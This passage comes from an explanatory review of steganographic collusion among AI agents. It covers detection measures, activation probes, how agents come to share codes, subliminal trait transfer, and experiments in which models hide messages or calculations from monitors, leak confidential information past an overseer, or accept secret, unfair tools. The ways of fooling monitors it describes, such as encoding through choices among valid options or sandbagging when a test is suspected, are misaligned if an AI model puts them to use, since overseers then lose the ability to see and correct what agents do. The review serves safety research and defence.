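and dividing it by I(receiver) gives a normalised gap of at most 1. Strictly, each score should be the best that a reader of that kind could achieve.

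In the delivery example, the task might be to guess whether a customer is behind on payments. One customer in ten is, so either reader can score 90% without the booking by always answering no. If the delivery company's agent can correctly infer the answer from the van every time, the agent's score rises to 100%. The sentinel, which sees only a request for a van, stays at 90%. The gap is 10 percentage points and the normalised gap is 1. The gap would be just as large if the sender imitated honest bookings perfectly, because the method does not test whether a message is unusual.

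Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a puzzle in which a model must track a coin through a series of flips. They trained one model to solve it in ordinary language. A second learned to write one codeword for heads and another for tails, and a third had two codewords for each. They then gave each model's reasoning to the others and measured how much it helped them name the coin's final state.

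The third model's own reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. With the ordinary model as sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92, so the reasoning was almost useless to a reader without the code. The second model knew half of the codewords, and the same reasoning raised its accuracy by 37 points, which gives

(52 − 37) / 52 = 0.29.

When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the gap was about zero. The number of unknown codewords didn't predict the gap by itself. The ordinary model lacked two codewords when it read the second model's reasoning, and the gap was 0.70. The second model also lacked two when it read the third's reasoning, but the gap was only 0.29.

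This shows that the measure responds to a code the experimenters planted. They used a model reading its own reasoning. They say the method extends easily to two separate agents, but they didn't test that in the coin experiment.

The result also depends on the sentinel. When Anwar and colleagues gave a sentinel more time to think, it worked out the codewords more often and the gap shrank. A less capable sentinel can produce a gap even when nobody has hidden anything. The gap can also be negative, as it was when a small model benefited more than the receiver from mostly readable text because it had done worse without help. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with the strongest. Messages between companies are harder to judge because the delivery company's agent knows its own routes and drivers, so it may learn more from an honest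 mention of "van B" than any outsider could.

The choice of task matters as much. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers unchanged. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer the original question, since the numbers were enough, but it rose sharply when the task was to find statements that the model was being tested. Likewise, a defender that tests only for leaked payment records would miss a leaked gate code.

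The measure also doesn't count a signal that anyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a warmer or colder tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without naming the nationality. Both the trained model and an untrained one could predict the loan decision from the summary with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. By their definition the summary wasn't steganographic, though a bank would surely want to know that its tone depended on nationality.

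To use the method, a defender must replay the message to the receiver in a safe setting and see what it does. The shop can't do this with another company's agent unless that company helps. A receiver that suspects a test could answer badly on purpose, and one that waits a month before acting on the secret would also pass.

### Statistics across many agents

A defender that cannot replay messages or see inside the agents has to rely on their behaviour. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) presents a detector for this situation on a platform shared by agents from several companies. The monitor can see the task and some or all of the messages, the tool calls and their timing, but not the models or their private instructions.

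The detector would combine several signs of coordination. It would run the same kind of task many times and estimate how strongly the agents' messages depend on the outcome, for example on which supplier wins a contract. It would shuffle the agents' identities and check whether the real pairing of agents and outcomes stands out from the shuffled ones. It would also look for unusual wording, regular delays and odd sequences of tool calls. It would then use episodes known to be honest to set its alarm threshold, so that at most 1% or 0.1% of them trigger it. In the planned test, an opponent would keep changing its code to lower the detector's score.

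So far this is only a design. Ghanem labels all the figures in the results tables as placeholders, so they are no evidence of how well the detector works. The theory doesn't depend on them. For any test that uses only the observed traffic,

share of colluders caught ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2),

where ε is Cachin's relative entropy for the whole of that traffic, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). To keep every monitor within five percentage points of its false-alarm rate, colluders would have to hold ε to 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits. The limit is a generous one. For the sender who chose van B in 15% of 66 bookings it allows a monitor to catch 60%, while the best possible test, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, catches 11%.

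The bound gets lower if the monitor sees only part of the traffic. Ghanem also expects an agent that selects among true statements, such as one choosing between two equally good vans, to be the hardest to catch, because it leaves few traces in wording or timing. Interfaces that accept only JSON or rewrite their inputs in a standard form should help the monitor, since they leave an agent fewer ways to signal. The detector still needs a sample of honest episodes from the cover distribution to set its alarm threshold, though a much smaller sample than a full description of that distribution would require.

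### Reading the agents' activations

A company that runs its own models can inspect their activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers. The shop could use a probe on its own agent if it ran the model on its own machines, but probably not on the delivery company's agent.

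Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on simulated committees in which some members had instructions to collude. They scored every agent and combined the scores to judge whether the group was colluding. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to a game of blackjack in which colluding players passed information about the cards through public signals. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen collusive episode above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. On each of four models, the best way of combining the scores reached 0.99 or 1.00. Language models that read only the transcript, without examples of the code, couldn't tell collusive episodes from honest ones.

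The best method differed between models and tasks, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which to use. The probes also transferred only partly to settings where agents had begun to collude without instructions. Reading the transcript helps least in those settings. In one of them, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

A more basic problem with the near-perfect scores is that a probe could achieve them by recognising the instruction to collude, which every colluder in the committees had received and no honest member had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, checked this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it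 separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But when they removed the instruction from the text and ran the same messages through the model again, the new probe's AUROC fell to 0.61.

Part of that fall may have occurred because the test texts differed from the probe's training texts. On two other models and a second task, the same probe design kept an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. To detect the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on the choices. This probe kept an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction, which suggests that the activations contain some information about an agent's decision.

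The detector is weak as an alarm. It caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one conversation in a thousand were collusive, checking 100,000 would catch 45 of the 100 real cases and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 23 would be right. The test also covered committee votes and code reviews in which the colluders had a private channel, rather than secrets hidden in message fields.

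Other researchers have looked for the secret itself. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) describes probes that read the hidden bits from the last layer of models trained to hide them, with 95–100% accuracy for most codes. On the same models before that training, this kind of probe reached only about 60%. A defender needs the activations of both versions to make this comparison, and must know the code to probe for individual bits. Such probes may also stop working, because *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) found that further training can teach a model to evade them, although well-chosen test inputs can still expose the secret.

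## How two agents come to share a code

The furniture shop's agent can leak a secret through its choice of van only if the delivery company's agent knows, or can guess, what each van stands for. Two agents are unlikely to agree on such a code by chance. If a field has four permitted values and there are four possible secrets, the sender can pair them in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. A receiver that picks one of these 24 codes at random reads one message in four correctly on average, which is no better than guessing without the message. Only one of the 24 codes lets it read every message correctly, and nine make it misread every message.

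Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, measure agreement by a pair's compatibility, J. This is the accuracy the receiver can expect on a new message when all K secrets are equally likely:

J = (1/K) Σₛ Σₘ P(sender writes m | secret s) × P(receiver guesses s | message m).

They compare it with V, the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows exactly how the sender chooses:

V = (1/K) Σₘ maxₛ P(sender writes m | secret s).

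J can never exceed V, but it can be much lower. If the shop's agent follows a fixed code from its first booking, V is 100% at once, while J may stay near chance until the other agent learns the code. The early bookings can still do harm if someone keeps them and decodes them later. In one analysis, Dineen and colleagues worked out a code from the final messages and true secrets of each game, then used it to decode messages from the fourth round. Their decoding was 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the receiver's had been at the time. It is not known whether an agent could reread its own old messages in this way.

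### Codes arranged in advance

The simplest way for two agents to share a code is to have it arranged in advance, as the secret keys are in the schemes of Simmons and of Hopper and colleagues. Whoever writes the instructions for two AI agents could include a code in them, or a developer could train one into a model, as Anwar and colleagues did with codewords for heads and tails.

But someone has to make the arrangement, and it may leave evidence in the agents' instructions or in an earlier conversation. If the agents belong to different companies, that person needs access to both agents.

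Outsiders can usually guess a code that needs no prior arrangement. The bidders in the FCC auction didn't have to agree on a code because the FCC had already numbered the markets, but everyone else could use the same numbers to read their signals.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two could not make a plan. Many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. In 1960 Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out as natural even though nobody arranged it. When he asked people to match a partner's choice of a letter or a number, the most common answers were "a" and "1", according to UC San Diego.

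Language models have focal points too. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When instructed to match an unknown partner's answers, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They struggled where the natural answer depended on culture or a feel for numbers.

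More reasoning did not help. When one model deliberated longer, it often chose the first option on the list. This was a poor rule because Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options, so each player saw a different order. Choosing the first option would work much better with a schema, which normally gives both agents the same permitted values in the same order.

Schroeder de Witt cites such results as evidence that agents could settle on a code without discussing it, and adds that their success seems to depend on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. The matching games are only partial evidence, because each requires a single matching answer, while a code for four secrets requires four matches at once.

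To test whole codes, Dineen and colleagues asked fresh copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to pair four values with four messages, some as senders and others as receivers. The instructions openly permitted signalling and asked for a one-to-one code. The researchers then had the sender use one of two codes, the one that senders and receivers both favoured or one that clashed with their expectations, and gave its messages to a new receiver.

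| Subject of the four messages | Agreement between separate copies | Accuracy before any feedback, favoured code | Accuracy before any feedback, clashing code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weather | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Stages of the day | 82% | 97% | 0% |
| Compass directions | 100% | 59% | 19% |
| Results of an inspection | 65% | 25% | 31% |

With the weather messages, the receiver expected the favoured code and could read it perfectly from the start. When the sender used the clashing code, that expectation made the receiver misread every message at first, but feedback corrected this by the eighth round. The four inspection messages all meant much the same thing, and the favoured code gave no head start with them. With the compass messages, copies that agreed perfectly when questioned separately did much worse in the game, so agreement under separate questioning is not a reliable guide to performance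 in the game.

Expectations matter more as the number of options grows. With 64 messages in a natural order, a receiver read 94% correctly before any feedback. When Dineen and colleagues shifted the code by half the list, accuracy started at zero and reached only 3% after 24 rounds, because 40 of the 64 messages had never come up. With 16 messages, accuracy on the shifted code rose from 3% to 69%. In another test, both agents could choose their own code for 64 sentences that differed only in a meaningless string of letters. Their accuracy was 91% before any feedback, possibly because both put the strings in alphabetical order. Each result comes from only four games, but they suggest that a field of arbitrary reference codes isn't safe just because its values mean nothing.

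A focal point also helps the monitor. A monitor that runs the same model can ask the model which code seems natural and try that one first. To check the result, though, the monitor has to know which secrets the sender held.

### Copies of the same model

People share focal points because they share a culture. Two copies of a model share all their training, so both are likely to choose the same options. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group.

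Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested whether one copy of a model can signal to another that has no access to its conversation. The sender gets two words, one of them a secret target, and writes a description of each. The receiver reads both descriptions and tries to name the target. Each pair of words is used twice, with the other word as the target the second time. A pair counts as a success only if the receiver is right both times, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

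When the sender could write anything, and could even state the answer openly, seven models scored between 69% and 100% on 300 pairs of words. Shirnin and Kudelya then told the sender to avoid signals that an outsider would notice, and counted a description as a failure if a small inspecting model flagged it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 92%, while the other six models scored between 5% and 64%.

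Some of the low scores may understate what the models can do. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 98% to 23%, mainly because it often reached its output limit while deliberating, before it had finished its descriptions. On the other hand, both players knew the rules and the receiver knew it was looking for a target, whereas an agent reading a delivery booking has no such hint. Shirnin and Kudelya also warn that the inspecting model's verdicts don't definitively measure how well a signal was hidden.

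### Learning from one bit of feedback

Agents with no shared code can build one if they find out when a guess was right. Philosophers and economists study this in signalling games, a type of model that goes back to David Lewis. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the simplest version, with two states of the world and two signals. Either signal can stand for either state, so there are two perfect codes and no reason to prefer one. The signals start out meaningless, and the players learn from rewards over many rounds.

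With four values and four secrets, there are 24 possible codes, and feedback on each guess lets the receiver eliminate some of them. A wrong guess rules out six of the 24, and a right one rules out 18. Dineen and colleagues calculate that if the sender keeps the same code, a receiver that tracks the remaining codes and always makes the most likely guess can expect 71% accuracy after four rounds and 97% after eight.

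Their sentence-selection game is the published test that most closely resembles a field with a fixed list of permitted values. In each round, the sender sees one of four secret values and chooses one of four summaries of the same public report. All four are faithful to the report, and none mentions the secret. The receiver sees the chosen summary and picks one of four actions, which counts as a correct guess if it matches the secret. Both agents then learn only whether the team scored. Nobody gives them a code, the receiver never sees the secret, and the order of the summaries changes every round. The instructions tell the sender to keep the secret confidential and both agents to maximise the team's score, but don't explain how to earn it.

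Dineen and colleagues ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairings of models, with no monitor. They then tested each pair on further messages without feedback. Six of the nine pairings ended above the 25% accuracy expected by chance. Pairs of Sol agents reached 95%, or about 1.6 of the 2 bits that a choice among four can carry. The result also depended on which model played which role. Sol learned to read messages from Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, but when the roles were reversed, Sonnet made the same guess on every final test and stayed at chance.

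Further games tested whether the agents' experience was responsible. The control scores for Sonnet and Sol differ because each experiment had its own set of 30 games.

| Sender and receiver | Condition | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Sol to Sol | Both agents keep their histories | 94.7% |
| Sol to Sol | Sender's history cleared every round | 38.8% |
| Sol to Sol | Receiver's history cleared every round | 24.7% |
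| Sol to Sol | Feedback throughout | 87.5% |
| Sol to Sol | Feedback stops after round eight | 58.1% |
| Sonnet to Sol | True feedback | 64.7% |
| Sonnet to Sol | No feedback | 25.0% |
| Sonnet to Sol | True feedback (separate games) | 53.3% |
| Sonnet to Sol | Feedback drawn at random from earlier rounds | 24.0% |

Feedback clearly drives the learning. The Sol pairs that stopped receiving feedback after round eight had reached 53.8% accuracy by then and hardly improved afterwards. Simple elimination would give 97% by the same round. The pairs fell short of that partly because a real sender may still be changing its code while the receiver tries to learn it.

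Without memory, the receiver's accuracy falls to chance. A sender without memory can still convey some information if it has stable habits. Sol usually chose the same sentence for one of the four secrets, and the receiver could learn that. For the other three, it tended to choose a sentence by its position in the list, which didn't help the receiver because the list changed every round. In a schema that always lists its values in the same order, the same habit would produce a stable code.

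Dineen and colleagues also replaced some of Sonnet's messages with sentences it had used for other secrets. When the new sentence differed from the original, Sol guessed the replacement's secret 74% of the time and the real one 8% of the time, so the choice of sentence carried the information.

In a related task, agents wrote their own messages after being instructed to maintain confidentiality, and a monitor checked each message. Pairs of Sol agents reached 98.8%, but a Sol receiver scored near chance when the sender was Luna, another GPT-5.6 model.

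These results depend on a score that rose only when the secret got through, which rewarded the disclosure that the instructions forbade. The set-up also determined what the code had to convey, because there were four secrets and four matching actions. The delivery company's agent could learn what van B means only if it can see a result that depends on the customer's debts. For instance, it might ask certain customers to pay in advance and later find out which of them would have failed to pay. Without such a result, the agents can rely only on their shared expectations.

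### Subliminal learning

Information can also pass between models that have no code in any ordinary sense. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or tree and had it continue sequences of numbers. The format allowed only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. From 30,000 answers, they removed those that broke the format and kept 10,000. They then trained a "student", which started as the same model without the instruction, to reproduce these sequences.

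The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls, and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Its answers shifted towards the teacher's choice for all ten animals and trees. Training on numbers from a teacher with no preference had no comparable effect.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student this way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to write insecure computer code, and such training was already known to make a model behave badly in general. They removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its number sequences. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

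A student picked up its teacher's preferences only if both started from the same or a closely matched model. Students generally did not pick up preferences from numbers generated by other models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other and reportedly started from the same initial model.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let A be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by AΔ. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step goes in the direction AᵀAΔ, and

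Δ · AᵀAΔ = |AΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the direction the teacher moved, whatever the data are about, as long as the teacher's outputs on those data changed at all. If the two had started with different weights, their outputs would differ for many other reasons, and imitation would no longer retrace the teacher's step. The theorem covers one small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect is after long training.

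The way a student is trained strongly affects whether it acquires its teacher's traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that restricts changes to a model's weights to a few directions. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. LoRA did strengthen the effect in their experiments. A student under the tightest LoRA restriction named its teacher's favourite animal, the cat, 87% of the time, while one whose weights could all change did so only 3% of the time. But the unrestricted student also acquired the preference when it had orders of magnitude more data, so LoRA is not the only cause.

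Subliminal learning resembles a hidden message in that the numbers are free choices, they pass a filter, and shared weights act as a shared code. But no sender picks a secret and encodes it. Although the owl-loving teacher was instructed to show that love in its answers, the teacher that wrote insecure code had no such instruction and still passed on its trait. Cloud and colleagues contrast the effect with steganography, which is deliberate.

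When Cloud and colleagues put the same sequences into a model's prompt instead of training it on them, its preferences did not change, so the student does not pick up the trait by reading the sequences. An agent that only receives a booking would not pick up a trait this way, though a later model might if a company trained it on stored messages between agents.

The teacher also passes on one of its dispositions, rather than a fact it chooses to send, such as a customer's account number. The disposition can be more complex than a preference for a particular animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a new skill, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in an agent task, but found that the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up.

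### Agents from different developers

A company might try to avoid shared codes by pairing agents from different developers. Subliminal learning mostly fails between unrelated models, which offers some support for this approach, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

Shirnin and Kudelya also tested mixed pairs, in which the sender and reader were different models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Copies of the same model scored 100% on the 30 word pairs, but only because Shirnin and Kudelya had selected word pairs that all three models had already solved. Mixed pairs scored between 40% and 83%, against a chance level of 25%. The lowest score is weak evidence of a shared code, because blind guessing would do at least as well about one time in 20. The highest, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reading messages from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is much too high to be luck.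 The senders were not told that a different model would read their messages, so they had no reason to adapt the messages to it.

Different developers train their models on much of the same human writing, so the models all learn alphabetical and numerical order. Two agents can share a code built on such conventions even if they come from different developers.

Feedback can make up for much of the difference in training between two agents. Sonnet and Sol come from competing companies, and without feedback Sol read Sonnet's choices no better than chance. After 24 rounds with true feedback, Sol's accuracy was between 49% and 65% in three sets of games. This is well below the 95% for two Sol agents, so the difference in training seems to slow the agents down. This difference gives the most protection when two agents exchange only a few messages and never learn the results.

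The developer's name is also a poor guide to whether two models are related. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both come from OpenAI, yet neither passed preferences to the other in Cloud and colleagues' experiment. But the furniture shop and the delivery company may buy their agents from different suppliers that both rent the same model. Cloud and colleagues add that training one model to imitate another, which is common in the industry, might make even unrelated models similar enough for subliminal learning.

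## What experiments on secret collusion have measured

The agents in Dineen and colleagues' games learned a code because their score rose only when the secret got through. Some researchers instead tell one model to hide a message and check whether another can read it. Others reward a result that agents can reach by hiding information, without telling them to hide anything. Still others give agents ordinary work and see whether they collude anyway. A model that hides messages well on request may never do it otherwise, so a success rate means little unless we know what the agents were told.

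### Hiding a message on request

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) say that *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* is the first study of secret collusion among advanced language models. They define collusion as coordination that departs from the rules a system's designer intended, and call it secret when the agents use steganography to make their messages look innocent. This definition excludes some coordination that agents hide from their overseers, such as plain-English messages on a private message board.

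Motwani and colleagues ran their test suite, CASE (Collusion and Steganographic Evaluation), on six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Some of the tests measure separate skills that hiding information requires, such as using a cipher or guessing which code a copy of the same model would choose. In others, models communicate, often in front of an overseer. The suite also includes case studies based on realistic situations.

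| Task | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---:|
| Choose the same whole number as a copy of itself | about 50% |
| Choose the same simple code as a copy | about 56% |
| Choose the same complex code as a copy | about 16% |
| Encode and decode text in Base64 | 92% |
| Encode and decode text with a cipher that shifts each letter | 54% |
| Encrypt text with a secret key, without tools | 0% |
| Coordinate through hidden messages without alerting the overseer | about 26% |

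GPT-4 could encrypt text if it had a tool for running code, but it had only limited success with the mathematics of perfect concealment. To conceal secrets perfectly, a sender has to match them with honest-looking messages so that each message appears exactly as often as it would in honest communication. GPT-4 could find a valid matching for up to about ten options, but the most efficient one only for two.

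Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from models of that time. They also saw ability rise sharply with GPT-4, a 2023 model, so their success rates are a poor guide to current models. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with tools can now build hidden channels that are much harder to detect.

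In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (posted in 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026), Zolkowski and colleagues asked later models to pass hidden messages, with and without a ready-made code, and to carry out hidden calculations, and checked whether a monitor noticed. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) report in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that the models could pass messages, but their best hidden calculation was tracking a two-valued variable through a few changes.

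### Separating the writer from the reader

Zolkowski and colleagues counted a message as a failure if the receiver could not reconstruct it, which leaves open whether the sender failed to hide it or the receiver failed to find it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, examined the two roles separately. They gave three small commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) an everyday request to answer, a short private message to hide in the answer, and one of six encoding rules. Each model wrote 2,400 texts and then tried to read its own. Gemini recovered 89% of its messages, Claude 59% and GPT 53%.

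A separate program, which was given each private message, tried to reconstruct it from the text by fixed procedures. It found the message in 168 (7%) of the 2,379 texts where the model had failed to read it. In the rest, either the writer had made a mistake or it had used a pattern that the program didn't recognise.

At first, the program found the message in 43% of Gemini's texts, the lowest share of the three models. Tailor and colleagues then looked through the texts and added six procedures for patterns in word lengths and initial letters, which raised Gemini's share to 71%, the highest of the three. The new procedures accounted for 706 texts, 675 of them by Gemini, although the instructions had not specified those patterns. As a check, Tailor and colleagues applied the procedures to 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and found no matches. The models correctly read another 946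 messages that neither the program nor a search for the message in plain words could find in the texts.

A defender who knows the encoding rule may therefore still search for the wrong pattern. But the receiver can also fail to decode an unusual pattern. Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the same 158 texts, nearly all by Gemini, which used one of the word-length patterns. Gemini decoded 157 of them, GPT decoded 19 and Claude decoded one, although all three knew the encoding rule.

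To find out where the weaker readers went wrong, Tailor and colleagues took 72 of Gemini's texts and split the task in two. They first explained to each reader how to extract the hidden symbols and asked it to do so, then asked it to turn the symbols into a message. GPT reconstructed 29 messages from the symbols it had extracted, and Claude reconstructed 25. Most of the difficulty was in finding the symbols, since GPT reconstructed all 72 messages and Claude 56 when they were given the correct ones.

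A correct answer may not show that a model decoded every character of a hidden message. When Tailor and colleagues edited texts so that the hidden message changed by one character, Gemini gave the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the edited one in four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was evidently reading the text. It may have treated the changed character as a misprint and corrected it to produce a more likely phrase.

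A high recovery rate is also not evidence that a message was concealed. All three models recovered the message from nearly all of 143 comparison texts in which it was plainly visible as a string of encoded characters, which a monitor would be unlikely to miss.

### Hiding a calculation

An agent may hide its intermediate reasoning as well as a finished message. For example, it might use a series of bookings to keep track of a plan that its overseers would forbid. Schulz and colleagues tested whether hiding reasoning in this way is harder than passing on known values.

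Schulz and colleagues asked eight leading models to write an ordinary answer and record ten values in its formatting. In one version the prompt supplied the values, and in the other the model had to work out each value from the one before. A monitoring model rated each answer's suspiciousness from 1 to 10, and a rating of 3 or less counted as covert. Several models recorded supplied values accurately without arousing suspicion. When they had to calculate the values, they usually got the first few right and guessed the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few internally and merely copied them into the answer. They also repeated Zolkowski and colleagues' hidden calculation and concluded that the small benefit reported there probably did not come from hidden reasoning.

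Training widened the gap between supplied values and values the model had to calculate. Schulz and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model from Alibaba for encoding hidden values accurately, and reduced the reward as the monitor grew more suspicious. The model recorded supplied values almost perfectly after about a hundred training steps, but was only 69% accurate on calculated values after 760 steps, when guessing would give 50%. When the researchers instead trained six models on worked examples, four of them, including this one, eventually learned a hidden calculation, but took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did to learn to pass on supplied values.

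The exception was a packing problem, in which a model chooses items for a bag with a weight limit by trying several combinations and keeping the best. Since the task doesn't determine which combinations to try, the model can use its choice of combinations to keep a hidden record. GPT-5.5 did this without a mistake over 24 steps, and its accuracy on the hidden task was 92%, compared with 46% when it had to answer at once. None of the other eight models could do this from instructions and examples alone. But the Qwen model that had stalled at 69% reached 100% on the packing problem within about 20 training steps.

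Schulz and colleagues changed one value in the record to check whether trained models were using it. The models trained on the packing problem carried the error forward instead of returning to the true sequence, except sometimes near the beginning. The researchers call this good but not conclusive evidence. They attribute the exception to the model having no other work to do at the points where it recorded the values. In prose, it had to calculate, encode and write a sensible sentence at once.

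### When hiding pays

Motwani and colleagues give a simple argument for why agents might start to hide information without any wish to deceive. Suppose an agent's reward is the sum of g, its success at the task, and h, its score for keeping to the rules. Collusion helps with the task whether or not it is secret, and the agent loses points for breaking the rules only if someone notices:

g(secret) = g(open) > g(honest),

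h(secret) = h(honest) > h(open).

If collusion adds five points to an agent's score and getting caught subtracts eight, an honest agent scores 0, an open colluder −3 and a secret colluder 5. Any training method that favours higher scores will therefore push agents towards secret collusion.

The assumption in this argument is that hiding always works. If the monitor catches a secret colluder with probability p, the expected score in this example is 5 − 8p, which is positive when p is below 62.5%. If the monitor caught half of all colluders, the expected score from collusion would still be positive unless the penalty were higher. But a higher penalty would also take more points from honest agents flagged by mistake.

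In one of their case studies, Motwani and colleagues made GPT-4 an investment adviser. They gave it inside information about companies, told it repeatedly not to share this, and mentioned that an overseer was reading its answers. GPT-4 refused to give advice on particular companies until the user supplied shared knowledge that the overseer supposedly lacked and that could be the basis for a code. It then passed on the information. This suggests that it had refused partly because it expected the overseer to notice, not only because of the instruction. But the user had supplied the means of hiding the information, and the receiver was a person, so the case does not show two agents starting to collude by themselves.

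In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), Mathew and colleagues had a sender and a receiver learn in two ways. In the first, reinforcement learning changed the models' weights, and hidden messages emerged under training against a monitor. In the second, the weights stayed fixed, and separate learner models read batches of labelled examples and rewrote the agents' instructions. Dineen and colleagues describe the resulting collusion as instrumental, meaning that the agents arrived at it as a way to earn their reward.

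These experiments establish that optimisation can produce a hidden code nobody asked for, which tests that ask models for one cannot do. Schulz and colleagues consider the conditions similar to those of real training, but the experiments do not establish how often real training rewards hidden messages. The learner models also had labels, which made it much easier to find out what worked, though several of Dineen and colleagues' pairs later managed without them.

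Penalizing particular words can also change how a model writes. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) describes training that rewarded a model for solving a problem and reduced the reward if its written reasoning contained certain strings. Those strings normally carried information the model needed for the solution, so it had a reason to express the same information differently. Schulz and colleagues point out that the models learned to avoid the penalized strings but did not disguise their reasoning as text about something else. A schema that removes a suspicious value might have a similar effect if the sender can move the signal to another field.

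Schulz and colleagues also tested a weaker form of pressure on the packing problem. They described a way of hiding the calculation to the models but rewarded only the final answer to the hidden task. The smaller Qwen model stayed at chance. A model with about eleven times as many parameters reached 100% by the thirtieth training step, and by then it was also keeping the hidden record perfectly, although it was never rewarded for that. Rewarding the answer was enough to make the larger model use a code it had been given, but this run did not require it to invent one.

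### Collusion without instructions

Whether agents collude in ordinary work depends on their willingness as well as their ability. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents in four-player games a secret tool that they could refuse. The agents played either a bluffing game or a game about sharing a polluted orchard. One tool was a private channel to another player, and the other gave the pair secret strategic advice. The wording of the offer made clear that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players.

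In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, 10 of 12 models accepted both tools, a private channel and advice, at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer, but both often accepted when the description of the tools was neutral. With that description, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the advice 49% of the time.

The near-universal acceptance may not reflect a preference for collusion. The same ten models also accepted fair tools, open to all players, at least 95% of the time, so they may simply accept whatever seems useful. The instruction to maximise points affected some models' decisions. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice 14% of the time instead of 100%, though it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models made the same decisions with or without the instruction. Whatever its reason, an agent that accepts a private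 channel does not need to hide anything in its public messages.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured advantage from agents' choices instead of asking agents whether they wanted it. They simulated teams that arrange hospital transfers, divide up software work or schedule meetings. In their main experiment, they gave two members of a team a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. For each agent, they calculated how much more it could have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if this missed gain was smaller for them than for their teammates.

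With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. A language model scored the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and its scores rose by a point or more for only two models. Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden collusion, which shows in the agents' actions but not in what they write.

A rise in 11 of 19 models is close to what chance would produce. If the channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about one time in three. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, and 15 or more would rise by chance only about one time in 100. The count of 11 doesn't reflect how large each change was, and on its own it is weak evidence of collusion without instructions.

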